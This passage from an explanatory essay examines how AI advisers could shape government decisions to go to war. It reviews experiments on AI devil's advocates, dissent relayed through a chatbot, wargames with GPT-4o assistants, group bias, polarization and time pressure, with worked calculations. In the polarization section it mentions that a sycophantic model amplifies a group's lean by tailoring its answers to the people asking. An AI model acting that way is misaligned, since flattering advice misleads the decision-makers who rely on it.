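A devil's advocate can also do harm by talking people out of good advice. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that supplied analysis and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but more likely to reject it when it was right. When the AI performed poorly, having it supply analysis reduced both errors.

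A calculation with invented numbers shows how this trade works. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and an objector makes a group reject an extra 20 per cent of its wrong answers and an extra 5 per cent of its right ones:

- Errors avoided: 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04
- Errors added: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

The group gains nothing from having an objector, and if the AI were more accurate, the objector would make the group's decisions worse. But wrongly rejecting the AI's advice and wrongly accepting it may not be equally harmful. If the AI recommends an attack, a leader might willingly reject several good recommendations to avoid one needless war. If it recommends restraint, the same objector could talk the group into a needless war.

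### Speaking for the junior member

In a cabinet, people with doubts often have less power than those without them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recreated this imbalance with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random, and the seniors decided whether the junior got a bonus. The groups chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe choice and juniors towards the bold one.

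Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o joined the chat after every eight messages and raised its own objections, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these messages, so they could not tell which objections came from the junior.

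| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Lee and colleagues expected the secret channel to protect juniors most, but it lowered juniors' sense of safety by 1.4 points in their statistical model. When the AI only raised its own objections, juniors felt no safer than without the AI, but they felt less marginalised and were more satisfied.

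Interviews suggest why. The seniors often disregarded the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This hurt nobody when the objection was the AI's own, but when it had come from the junior, the junior saw it ignored and could not defend it without revealing who had raised it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn to speak, and one disliked how formal it made the idea sound. Another participant wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. That question would trouble an official much more if the decision led to a war.

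The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI made little difference to their decisions. Since neither task had a right answer, the experiment cannot show whether siding with the juniors more often would have led to better decisions. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and they were strangers typing under pseudonyms. Cabinet colleagues who had worked together for years would probably recognise whose objection the AI was relaying.

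The dissenters in this experiment wanted to take a risk, so helping a lone dissenter does not necessarily promote peace. In a cabinet that leans towards waiting, the lone dissenter may want to strike.

An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports on 48 people in 12 groups with the same roles and tasks, and an AI that only raised its own objections. Satisfaction rose among seniors and juniors. Juniors' feeling of safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, a change small enough to be chance. These groups are almost certainly half of the later experiment rather than a separate one, because the juniors' safety score with the AI and its spread are identical, and some of the quotations match almost word for word. One senior found the AI a useful trigger at first but said that, as the discussion went on, "I kind of tended to ignore it".

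### Quiet members and a favourite option

The facilitation experiment by Alsobay and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a human facilitator and with a single message urging people to share what they knew. Groups of five had to pool facts scattered among them to find the best host city. Neither the message nor the human facilitator had a clear effect on how many facts came up. The AI did better, possibly because it addressed members by name more often, in 68 per cent of its messages against 25 per cent for the human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the AI's groups and in 39 per cent of the groups without help.

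None of the three kinds of help significantly improved the final choice. Thirty per cent of groups with a human facilitator chose the best city, as did 21 per cent of groups with the message and 31 per cent of groups with no help. The study did not measure whether dissenters felt safe. The closest questions were about whether people felt able to contribute and to influence the decision, and the answers barely differed between conditions.

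The data contain a hint about what might have worked better. Alsobay and colleagues gave each city a score based on the good and bad facts that a group had mentioned. They then estimated how each score affected the odds of choosing the best city over the one that everyone had favoured at the start:

- One more point for the best city multiplied the odds by e^0.395, or 1.5.
- One point less for the favourite multiplied them by e^0.734, or 2.1.

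If these estimates are causal, a facilitator should spend less effort collecting the merits of every option and more finding faults in the favourite. They may not be causal, because the experiment did not assign the facts that each group discussed. But groups did choose better in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, where the AI had instructions to argue against a hasty consensus.

### Snow Globe

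In April 2025, the CIA ran a wargame with In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investment firm that it helped to create. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the agency's journal, describes how six people worked on a response to a geopolitical crisis. Each could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, with a choice of six temperaments: Pacifist, Aggressor, Tactician, Strategist, Detail Oriented and Big Picture.

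The assistants behaved in character. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it gave a detailed list of aggressive ones. When a player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, it covered the short and long term but steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role. Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, which is the kind of help a group with too few options needs.

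Three-quarters of six people is four and a half, so not all six can have answered that question. All the survey figures would fit four respondents, in which case three said yes. Even if the players were a random sample of intelligence officers, the true share who would say yes could then be anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. No group played the same crisis without AI, so the game cannot show whether the extra options were any good or whether the players would have thought of them anyway.

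All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". But the countries in the scenario were given fictional names, and finding invented detail convincing doesn't show that a player could recognise it as invented. Brennan and colleagues consider a model's ability to invent plausible detail an advantage in a wargame, but it would be a serious fault in a cabinet room.

In tests before the game, answers from Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomacy even when the assigned temperament called for something else. A larger model did this less. A president who consulted a Pacifist and an Aggressor might therefore believe that the advice covered the full range of opinion, when the choice of model had already narrowed it.

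### Procedures for a crisis meeting

Together, the experiments and the failures in earlier cases support a few modest rules, but nobody has tested the full set in a cabinet or a similar group.

Advisers should write down their judgements before they see the AI's. In the cascade example, this order made the group right 91 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. It also gives the president a record of who doubted the plan before seeing the AI's judgement. But people tend to defend what they have already written. Advisers could reduce this problem by giving probabilities, which are easier to revise than a yes or no, and sending them privately to whoever runs the meeting.

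Once an option is ahead, the AI should state the strongest case against it, which it can do without the personal consequences a human adviser may face. This rule has to apply to whichever option leads, including waiting, or it becomes a rule against force. Before making that case, the AI should also give its own forecast in a separate session that does not reveal what the president prefers. The forecast is evidence about the plan's merits, whereas the objection is not, because the AI would be required to object to any leading option.

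The group also needs to answer the objection, since the seniors in the Korean groups easily ignored it. Lee and colleagues suggest that each member write a short reply before the group votes. They also think designers might save objections for when a group converges quickly or is about to decide, rather than raising one every few minutes.

A model could help find officials who actually disagree, which is more useful than having it play the dissenter. If Kennedy had had such a model in 1961, with access to Thomas Mann's and Chester Bowles's memoranda, he could have learned whom to question about the Bay of Pigs landing. The group would then have heard objections from people who believed them. This works only if officials are willing to repeat in front of the president what they wrote to a colleague.

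Officials should also put the question to several different models to find where their answers differ. The models make so many of the same errors that a majority vote among them is weak evidence. If two models predict that an adversary will back down and a third predicts that it will shoot, the president should see all three answers and the assumption behind the disagreement, which an average would hide. Changing the data and the wording of the question may reveal more than switching models.

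The government should keep the prompts and all the outputs, including those nobody forwarded, so that others can see whether an official picked the most convenient answer. If other departments can read the prompts before the meeting, they can spot any that presuppose an answer. However, officials who expect an inquiry or a leak may put their real questions to a private chatbot, which leaves no official record.

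All of this takes time. Kennedy had six days before he had to say anything in public, but a government with six hours might manage only the first rule and one round of objections.

### Proposals from Canberra and Tokyo

The Australian National University ran a much broader project on AI and decisions to go to war, with money from Australia's Department of Defence. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, published in August 2025, collects the project's recommendations in 19 short briefs. The researchers based these recommendations on workshops, theory and a few surveys, and discussed them with Australian officials.

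Several briefs discuss who should take part in these decisions. Jenny Davis wants "experts in the loop", meaning senior people who know the subject and have enough technical training to question the software. Technicians alone would not be enough, because they may understand the model but not the adversary. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of technical, legal, political and ethical specialists to advise the people who decide. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think AI could help leaders see when an adversary is acting out of fear, and when their own moves have caused it. Thompson did some of this for Kennedy. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that data cannot replace personal contact between leaders.

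Some of the briefs are about how long decisions should take. Erskine and Davis warn governments not to shorten the checks on AI output as people come to trust it. Neil Renic argues for deliberately building extra time into the process, and for virtual-reality exercises to find out how fast people can make a decision before they stop exercising judgement. Osonde Osoba supports rules for responsible use but describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures weaken deterrence by lengthening the time a state needs to respond. The briefs do not establish how much extra time is too much, and the answer probably differs between a blockade and a missile warning.

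Erskine also recommends designing these systems so that nobody mistakes them for responsible agents. They should not imitate people, and they should remind users of their limits. This is sensible protection against deference, but it may also make it easier for a president to dismiss an AI dissenter's objections. One of the Korean seniors said that the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Linking each objection to a document or a named official might reduce this problem, because the president would then be weighing the evidence rather than the machine.

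Yee-Kuang Heng, of the University of Tokyo, argues in another brief that governments should not let work on improving AI models crowd out work on improving the people who use them. Heng wants AI literacy training for intelligence teams that work with these systems, drawing on "futures literacy" courses that teach civil servants to think through threats and uncertainties. Heng also wants Australia's net assessment staff, who compare the strengths of rival states, to have a standing duty to challenge AI-enabled analysis, because the habit of questioning AI output has to form before a crisis.

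The evidence on AI literacy is encouraging but mixed. In the CIA's game, the only player who asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning had much more experience of writing prompts than the others. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians. But in the nine-country survey, people with a middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, and a half-day course could easily leave officials with that level of knowledge. It would be safer to teach a few specific habits, such as asking for sources and asking the opposite question, and then test whether officials still use them when they are tired and in a hurry.

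Governments have more experience with asking people to challenge official thinking than with using AI to do it. After an official inquiry criticised Britain's decision to invade Iraq, the Ministry of Defence issued a handbook in 2018, *The Good Operation*, which encourages everyone involved in planning an operation to question the plan. In the most famous American case, the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet forces in 1976. Team B argued that the agency had been complacent, and its report helped to harden American views of the Soviet Union, but much of what it said about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated. Being challenged makes a group reconsider its views, but it can also leave the group more frightened than the facts warrant.

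### Leaders who switch it off

The obvious objection is that a leader who dislikes dissent won't allow it. Kennedy wanted his advisers to argue during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, after the public humiliation of the Bay of Pigs had taught him how harmful their silence could be. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to disband its Office of Net Assessment, which had spent half a century questioning the department's assumptions, and to plan a replacement that fitted his own priorities. A minister who can close such an office could easily change a chatbot's settings.

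Leaders might also switch the AI off even if they don't mind dissent. In the reoffending experiment, the most accurate groups felt they had worked together worst. A president who judges advice by how well the meeting went would drop the tool that was helping, or could keep it and choose a more agreeable temperament for it, as the players of Snow Globe were free to do.

One defence is to build the procedures into committees that meet without the leader. If the Deputies Committee had to attach the case against each option to the papers it sends up, the president would receive that case by default and would have to act visibly to stop it. This works only while the committees prepare the decision. Before the attack on Iran, Trump relied on a small circle and left the military planners out, and a rule for committee papers would not have applied to those conversations.

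A legislature could go further by funding government AI systems only if they keep full logs, and by reading those logs after a war. That might make officials more careful about what they ask. These measures could not force a president to consult the official system or read its output.

The strength of the objection depends on why the leader dislikes dissent. Leaders who mainly fear losing face, or fear that a critic is gathering support against them, might accept criticism from software that they would punish a minister for making. The procedures would most help leaders who have nothing against dissent but whose advisers keep quiet, as Kennedy's did in 1961. They would not help with a leader who has heard the objections to his plan and made up his mind, as Trump apparently had about Hormuz.

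## When the group dampens escalation and when it amplifies it

Getting more views into a meeting only helps if the group handles them well, and experiments on groups give little support to the hope that it will. People often hope so because colleagues can catch each other's mistakes and calm an angry leader. If groups did this, a government could tolerate an AI adviser that leaned towards force, since the meeting would correct it.

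### Biases that survive a meeting

Hawkish biases are psychological biases that make the use of force look more attractive than the evidence warrants. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested three of them in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022).

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because the other side made it. In a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when they believed Palestinians had written it.

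The intentionality bias leads people to see harmful side effects as deliberate. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had done the harm intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped intentionally.

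People also take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would kill 600. Most (72 per cent) preferred saving 200 for certain to a gamble on saving everyone. When the same certain option was described as 400 deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. A government that is losing a war sees its choices as losses, and escalation is often the gamble that might avoid them.

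Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments comparing bias in people who decided alone with bias in groups, some made up of equals and others under a leader. Researchers measure this kind of bias by giving people different versions of the same problem and comparing their answers. The groups were just as biased as the individuals, and neither group structure significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

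The reason may be that pooling opinions removes only the errors that people do not share, as with the panels of similar AI models. Discussion could remove a shared bias only if somebody noticed it, and people rarely notice a bias that everyone in the group shares.

In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the findings to Ukraine. Vladimir Putin might take bigger military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and Kertzer thought group deliberation was unlikely to reduce that tendency. Carly Wayne, another of the researchers, said the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making".

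The experiments did not include an AI adviser, and the participants were not officials with careers and lives at stake. The researchers also chose biases that other scholars had already linked to hawkishness. The results therefore show that groups do not correct these three biases, not that groups are more warlike than individuals overall.

An AI system might do better than a meeting at keeping officials from judging a peace offer by who made it. A model could remove the name and summarise the terms before officials saw the offer. It could also describe each option both as lives saved and as lives lost. But a model that learned from human writing may have absorbed the same biases as people, so someone would need to test it with both wordings of a problem, as researchers do with people.

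### Hawks and doves in the Cabinet Room

Advisers also differ in their views, and those views affect what a group decides. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) examined the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 to find out whether more hawkish advisers led to more aggressive decisions.

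Jost and colleagues could not ask the participants about their views, so they estimated each person's hawkishness from his or her biography. They used a Cold War survey of American foreign policy elites to train a computer program to predict views on the use of force from party, education, military service and similar traits. They then used the program to give each of the 1,134 people in the meetings a hawkishness score between 0 and 1. For each meeting, they averaged the advisers' scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more often.

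Moving from the most dovish to the most hawkish set of advisers raised the expected number of conflictual decisions from 0.14 to 0.42 per meeting. These decisions ranged from threatening an adversary to using force against it. The president's own hawkishness score made almost no difference (0.26 against 0.28), but the data cover only eight presidents, so one unusual president could have distorted that result.

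Few real personnel changes are as large as the gap between those extremes. The same statistical model implies that a 0.1 rise in the advisers' average increases the expected number of conflictual decisions by about 35%. A president could raise the average that much by letting different advisers do most of the talking.

The records also suggest how advisers have this effect. In a sample of meetings, about a third of what presidents said was a request for information or opinions. Within an administration, the most hawkish speaker used fewer words connected with diplomacy than the least hawkish one, and the gap was about 73 per cent of the average speaker's use. Hawks also talked more about threats and violence, so they gave presidents a different description of the crisis as well as a different recommendation.

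Jost and colleagues could not assign advisers to meetings at random, and a dangerous month may both lead to aggressive decisions and make hawks talk more in meetings. They controlled for the subject of each meeting and for recent challenges to the United States. They also found that American involvement in military disputes rose with the hawkishness of the most senior advisers, a comparison that does not depend on who spoke at which meeting. Their hawkishness scores are a weaker point, because two officials with the same background get the same score whatever they believe.

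Hawks may also have an advantage in the argument. FIU's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making* describes a talk in which Robert Schub, one of the four researchers, argues that hawks win because others defer to them. Conservative leaders are especially likely to defer to hawks. Experience and social connections do not seem to give advisers more influence.

Whether an AI adviser leans hawkish or dovish depends on the model, the language and the wording of the question. It can produce any amount of text, so it could easily supply much of what the group hears. If officials paid as much attention to it as to a colleague, it would make aggressive decisions less likely when it leaned dovish and more likely when it leaned hawkish. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaders already design their meetings partly to regulate how much influence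 advisers have, so they can limit an AI adviser's influence too.

### Group polarization

Discussion can also change a group's position even when nobody new joins. People who lean one way often lean further that way after talking together, which psychologists call group polarization. James Stoner noticed a version of this in 1961, when management students mostly recommended riskier choices after a discussion than they had on their own. Later experiments showed that groups that started cautious often became more cautious.

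The effect also appears in political discussions. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students became more favourable to President de Gaulle after discussing him and more critical of Americans after discussing them. In an experiment in Colorado in 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups of liberals from one city and groups of conservatives from another discuss subjects that included an international climate treaty. Most groups became more extreme, and opinions within each group became more alike.

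Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans. In a group that leans towards a strike, most of the arguments raised will favour a strike, so each member hears new reasons for a view they already held. Members also compare themselves with the others, and someone who wants to seem resolute may move a little beyond the average. A 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg found support for both explanations, with stronger effects for the exchange of arguments.

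AI could strengthen the first process. If officials ask a model for reasons to do what they already favour, they will get more reasons, and get them faster, than the group could have produced. Asking for the opposite case would weaken the process. The second process may work differently with AI, because officials who want to look tougher than their colleagues have little reason to compete with a chatbot in this way.

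Polarization is common but not universal. Groups that begin evenly split often move towards the middle. Groups also do not polarize consistently in James Fishkin's "deliberative polls", where members of the public receive balanced briefing papers and talk with a trained moderator. A cabinet with a clear favourite option, a one-sided briefing and its leader chairing the discussion has few of these protections.

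### A worked example

A small calculation shows how polarization and AI advice could combine. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures a group's willingness to use force, and the group starts at 6. Discussion multiplies its distance from the midpoint of 5 by 1.3. Without AI, it ends at:

5 + 1.3 × (6 − 5) = 6.3

Now suppose the group hears from an AI before the discussion and gives its advice a weight of 40 per cent. If the AI advises 4, the group's position before the discussion is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. It then ends at:

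5 + 1.3 × (5.2 − 5) = 5.26

If the AI echoes the group's lean and advises 7, the position before the discussion is 6.4, and the group ends at:

5 + 1.3 × (6.4 − 5) = 6.82

The group trusts the AI equally in both cases. That trust makes the group about one point less willing to use force in the first case and half a point more willing in the second.

The effect of the advice depends on how it compares with the group's starting point of 6, not with the midpoint. An AI that advises 5.5 mildly favours force, but it would still restrain this group, which would end at 6.04. A sycophantic model is more likely to amplify the group's lean, because it adjusts its answer to the people asking.

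The timing of the advice matters too:

| | AI advises 4 | No AI | AI advises 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group hears the AI before the discussion | 5.26 | 6.30 | 6.82 |
| Group hears the AI after the discussion | 5.38 | 6.30 | 6.58 |

If the group receives the AI's advice before its discussion, the discussion also magnifies the effect of that advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 1.56 points in this order, compared with 1.20 when the AI comes last. A group that is unsure which way its AI leans would therefore risk less by holding its discussion before consulting it.

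The calculation probably overstates the dovish AI's effect. It gives all advice the same weight, but Ilan Yaniv and others have found that people give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion. If the group gave the dovish AI's advice a weight of only 20 per cent, the group would end at 5.78. The dovish AI would then reduce the group's willingness to use force by 0.52 points, the same amount by which the hawkish AI increased it, even though the dovish advice was twice as far from the group's starting point.

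The calculation also leaves out most of what happens in a real meeting. Its members have no separate views, and the leader's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. The AI gives a number instead of reasons, so a good argument and a poor one have the same effect. An AI that advised exactly 6 would change nothing in the calculation, but in a real cabinet it could make everyone more confident. The calculation produces a score, such as 6.82 out of 10, while a government must either strike or not, so a small shift in the score may make no difference or may be just enough to change the decision. The calculation also omits time pressure and the adversary, which both need a fuller discussion.

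### Faster advice and slower checking

If Kennedy had been forced to decide on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, he might well have ordered air strikes instead of a blockade. Anything that shortens deliberation could therefore lead a group to act on its first reaction.

AI could shorten the group's deliberation by producing assessments and options in minutes. A leader who has a finished paper by nine in the morning may see no reason to wait until the evening to decide. If the adversary is also using AI to act faster, waiting will seem dangerous. In an episode of the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the risks of conflict at "machine speed", particularly for states whose nuclear forces might not survive an attack. Leaders of these states would have the strongest reason to fire before checking a warning.

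However, officials have to check what the AI tells them, which takes time. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that these systems produce more data as well as sort through it, and someone must weigh and authenticate the additional material. They also warn that a government that spends too long checking may always be reacting to the adversary's last move.

An experiment by Christopher Whyte suggests that the effect depends on the AI's role. According to a summary by the VCU Wilder School, military and policy professionals took part in two large simulations with no AI, AI as a decision aid, or AI with the authority to decide. When the AI was in charge across several areas, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis. Cabinets are most likely to use AI as an aid, so it may not prompt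 them to do much extra checking.

Both arguments could be right, because they concern different parts of the work. Suppose a government has eight hours to respond to an attack on one of its ships, and its staff normally need five hours to write an options paper, leaving three for debate. If an AI drafts the paper in half an hour and the staff check it for two hours, the group has five and a half hours for debate. But if the president uses the same software, skips the checking and decides an hour after receiving the draft, the group has only one hour for debate.

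In 1991 Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster found that group members judged a dissenter more harshly when the dissent came close to a deadline. Janice Kelly and Steven Karau concluded in 1999 that time pressure could improve or worsen a group's choice, depending partly on what its members initially preferred. Carsten De Dreu reported in 2003 that negotiators under time pressure relied more on stereotypes and reached poorer agreements.

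People also seem to need time to disagree with an AI. In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people given longer to decide were better at moving away from an AI's wrong answer. Their participants worked alone on ordinary prediction tasks.

These findings suggest that time pressure makes a group rely more on its initial leaning and on whatever advice is available. If time pressure raised the weight the group gives the AI from 40 to 60 per cent in the worked example, the group would end at 4.74 with the dovish AI and 7.08 with the hawkish one. Its decision would therefore depend even more on which AI it used. The deadline might also change the advice itself, as it seemed to when GPT-5.2 played Payne's wargame.

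### Crisis games with a rival's AI

A group also has to interpret the actions of an adversary that may be using AI too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that tested whether knowing about a rival's AI changes how people respond. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State.

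CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. One group received an intelligence estimate of how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which CSIS had scripted so that the crisis got worse whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

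Most comparisons showed no significant difference between the conditions. Players chose a similar mix of responses and rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same. In the third round, however, players who knew little about Purple's AI chose a stronger conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to persuade the rival to stop. Those who knew more chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out.

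There was a hint of this in the first round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest type of signal ten times, while the others chose it four times. They thought Purple's systems would notice a weak signal. The other players more often chose mid-level signals, to test how Purple would react.

CSIS concludes from the games that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but the games cannot support such a broad claim. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them cannot show the effect of AI's presence. With about 15 players in each condition, the games could reliably detect only a difference of roughly one standard deviation or more, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

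The third-round result is fragile too. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the conditions, and even if none of the differences were real, six independent tests would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. The players in each room also talked to one another. If one persuasive person argued for escalating to de-escalate and the others followed, their choices would come from one conversation but be counted as separate decisions. CSIS calls for more participants, more players from outside the United States, and a condition in which the rival has no AI.

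The players' discussions are at least as useful as the statistics. Players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and ships to find out what Purple's AI was doing, but they worried that Purple would see this as preparation for an attack. Some also noticed that attacking Purple's communications might leave its AI with old information, so that it would give Purple's leaders worse advice at the most dangerous moment.

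### Who chose the move

Experts judge AI differently when it belongs to a rival. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. But they were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the rival's weapon was AI-enabled, as Chivvis and Kavanagh noted.

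The greater readiness to retaliate may be justified. A state that deploys an unreliable weapon is responsible for the results, and punishing it may persuade it to be more careful. Retaliation makes less sense as a response to hostile intent, because a malfunction is weak evidence of what the other government wants.

The experts answered as individuals, so the surveys cannot show what a cabinet would do. The experiments by Kertzer and colleagues suggest that discussion would not help much, because groups were as prone as individuals to see harm as deliberate. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite a similar argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis that people see others' actions as more centralised, coordinated and intentional than they are.

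Another calculation with invented numbers shows how far this could mislead a group. Suppose an unmanned Chinese boat rams an American ship, and officials had previously thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Beijing had decided to attack. If it has, a ramming is 60 per cent likely. If it has not, the chance is 5 per cent when people control the boat and 20 per cent when software does, because the software sometimes malfunctions. After the ramming, the chance that Beijing has decided to attack is:

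- 57 per cent if people control the boat
- 25 per cent if software controls it
- 35 per cent if officials think either is equally likely

A group that assumes a person chose the move will think an attack is more likely than not, when the evidence supports only about one chance in three. Conversely, if a Chinese officer did order the ramming and the group dismisses it as a malfunction, the group will put the risk of an attack at 25 per cent instead of 57.

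When it is unclear who chose the move, advisers can also interpret it to fit what they already expected. A hawk can call the ramming a deliberate test of American resolve and a dove can call it a software fault, and neither can prove the other wrong. If most of the group are hawks, discussion will probably make the group more certain that the ramming was a test, even though nobody has learned anything new about the boat. An American AI system could list both explanations and estimate their odds, but the estimate would depend on a guess about how often the Chinese software fails.

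The adversary's explanation may not show whether the ramming was deliberate, because a government that ordered it could falsely blame its software. Withdrawing the other unmanned boats would be more convincing evidence of an accident, because the adversary would be giving up something useful in an attack. The American group could ask for that and wait a few hours for an answer, if the delay were not too risky.
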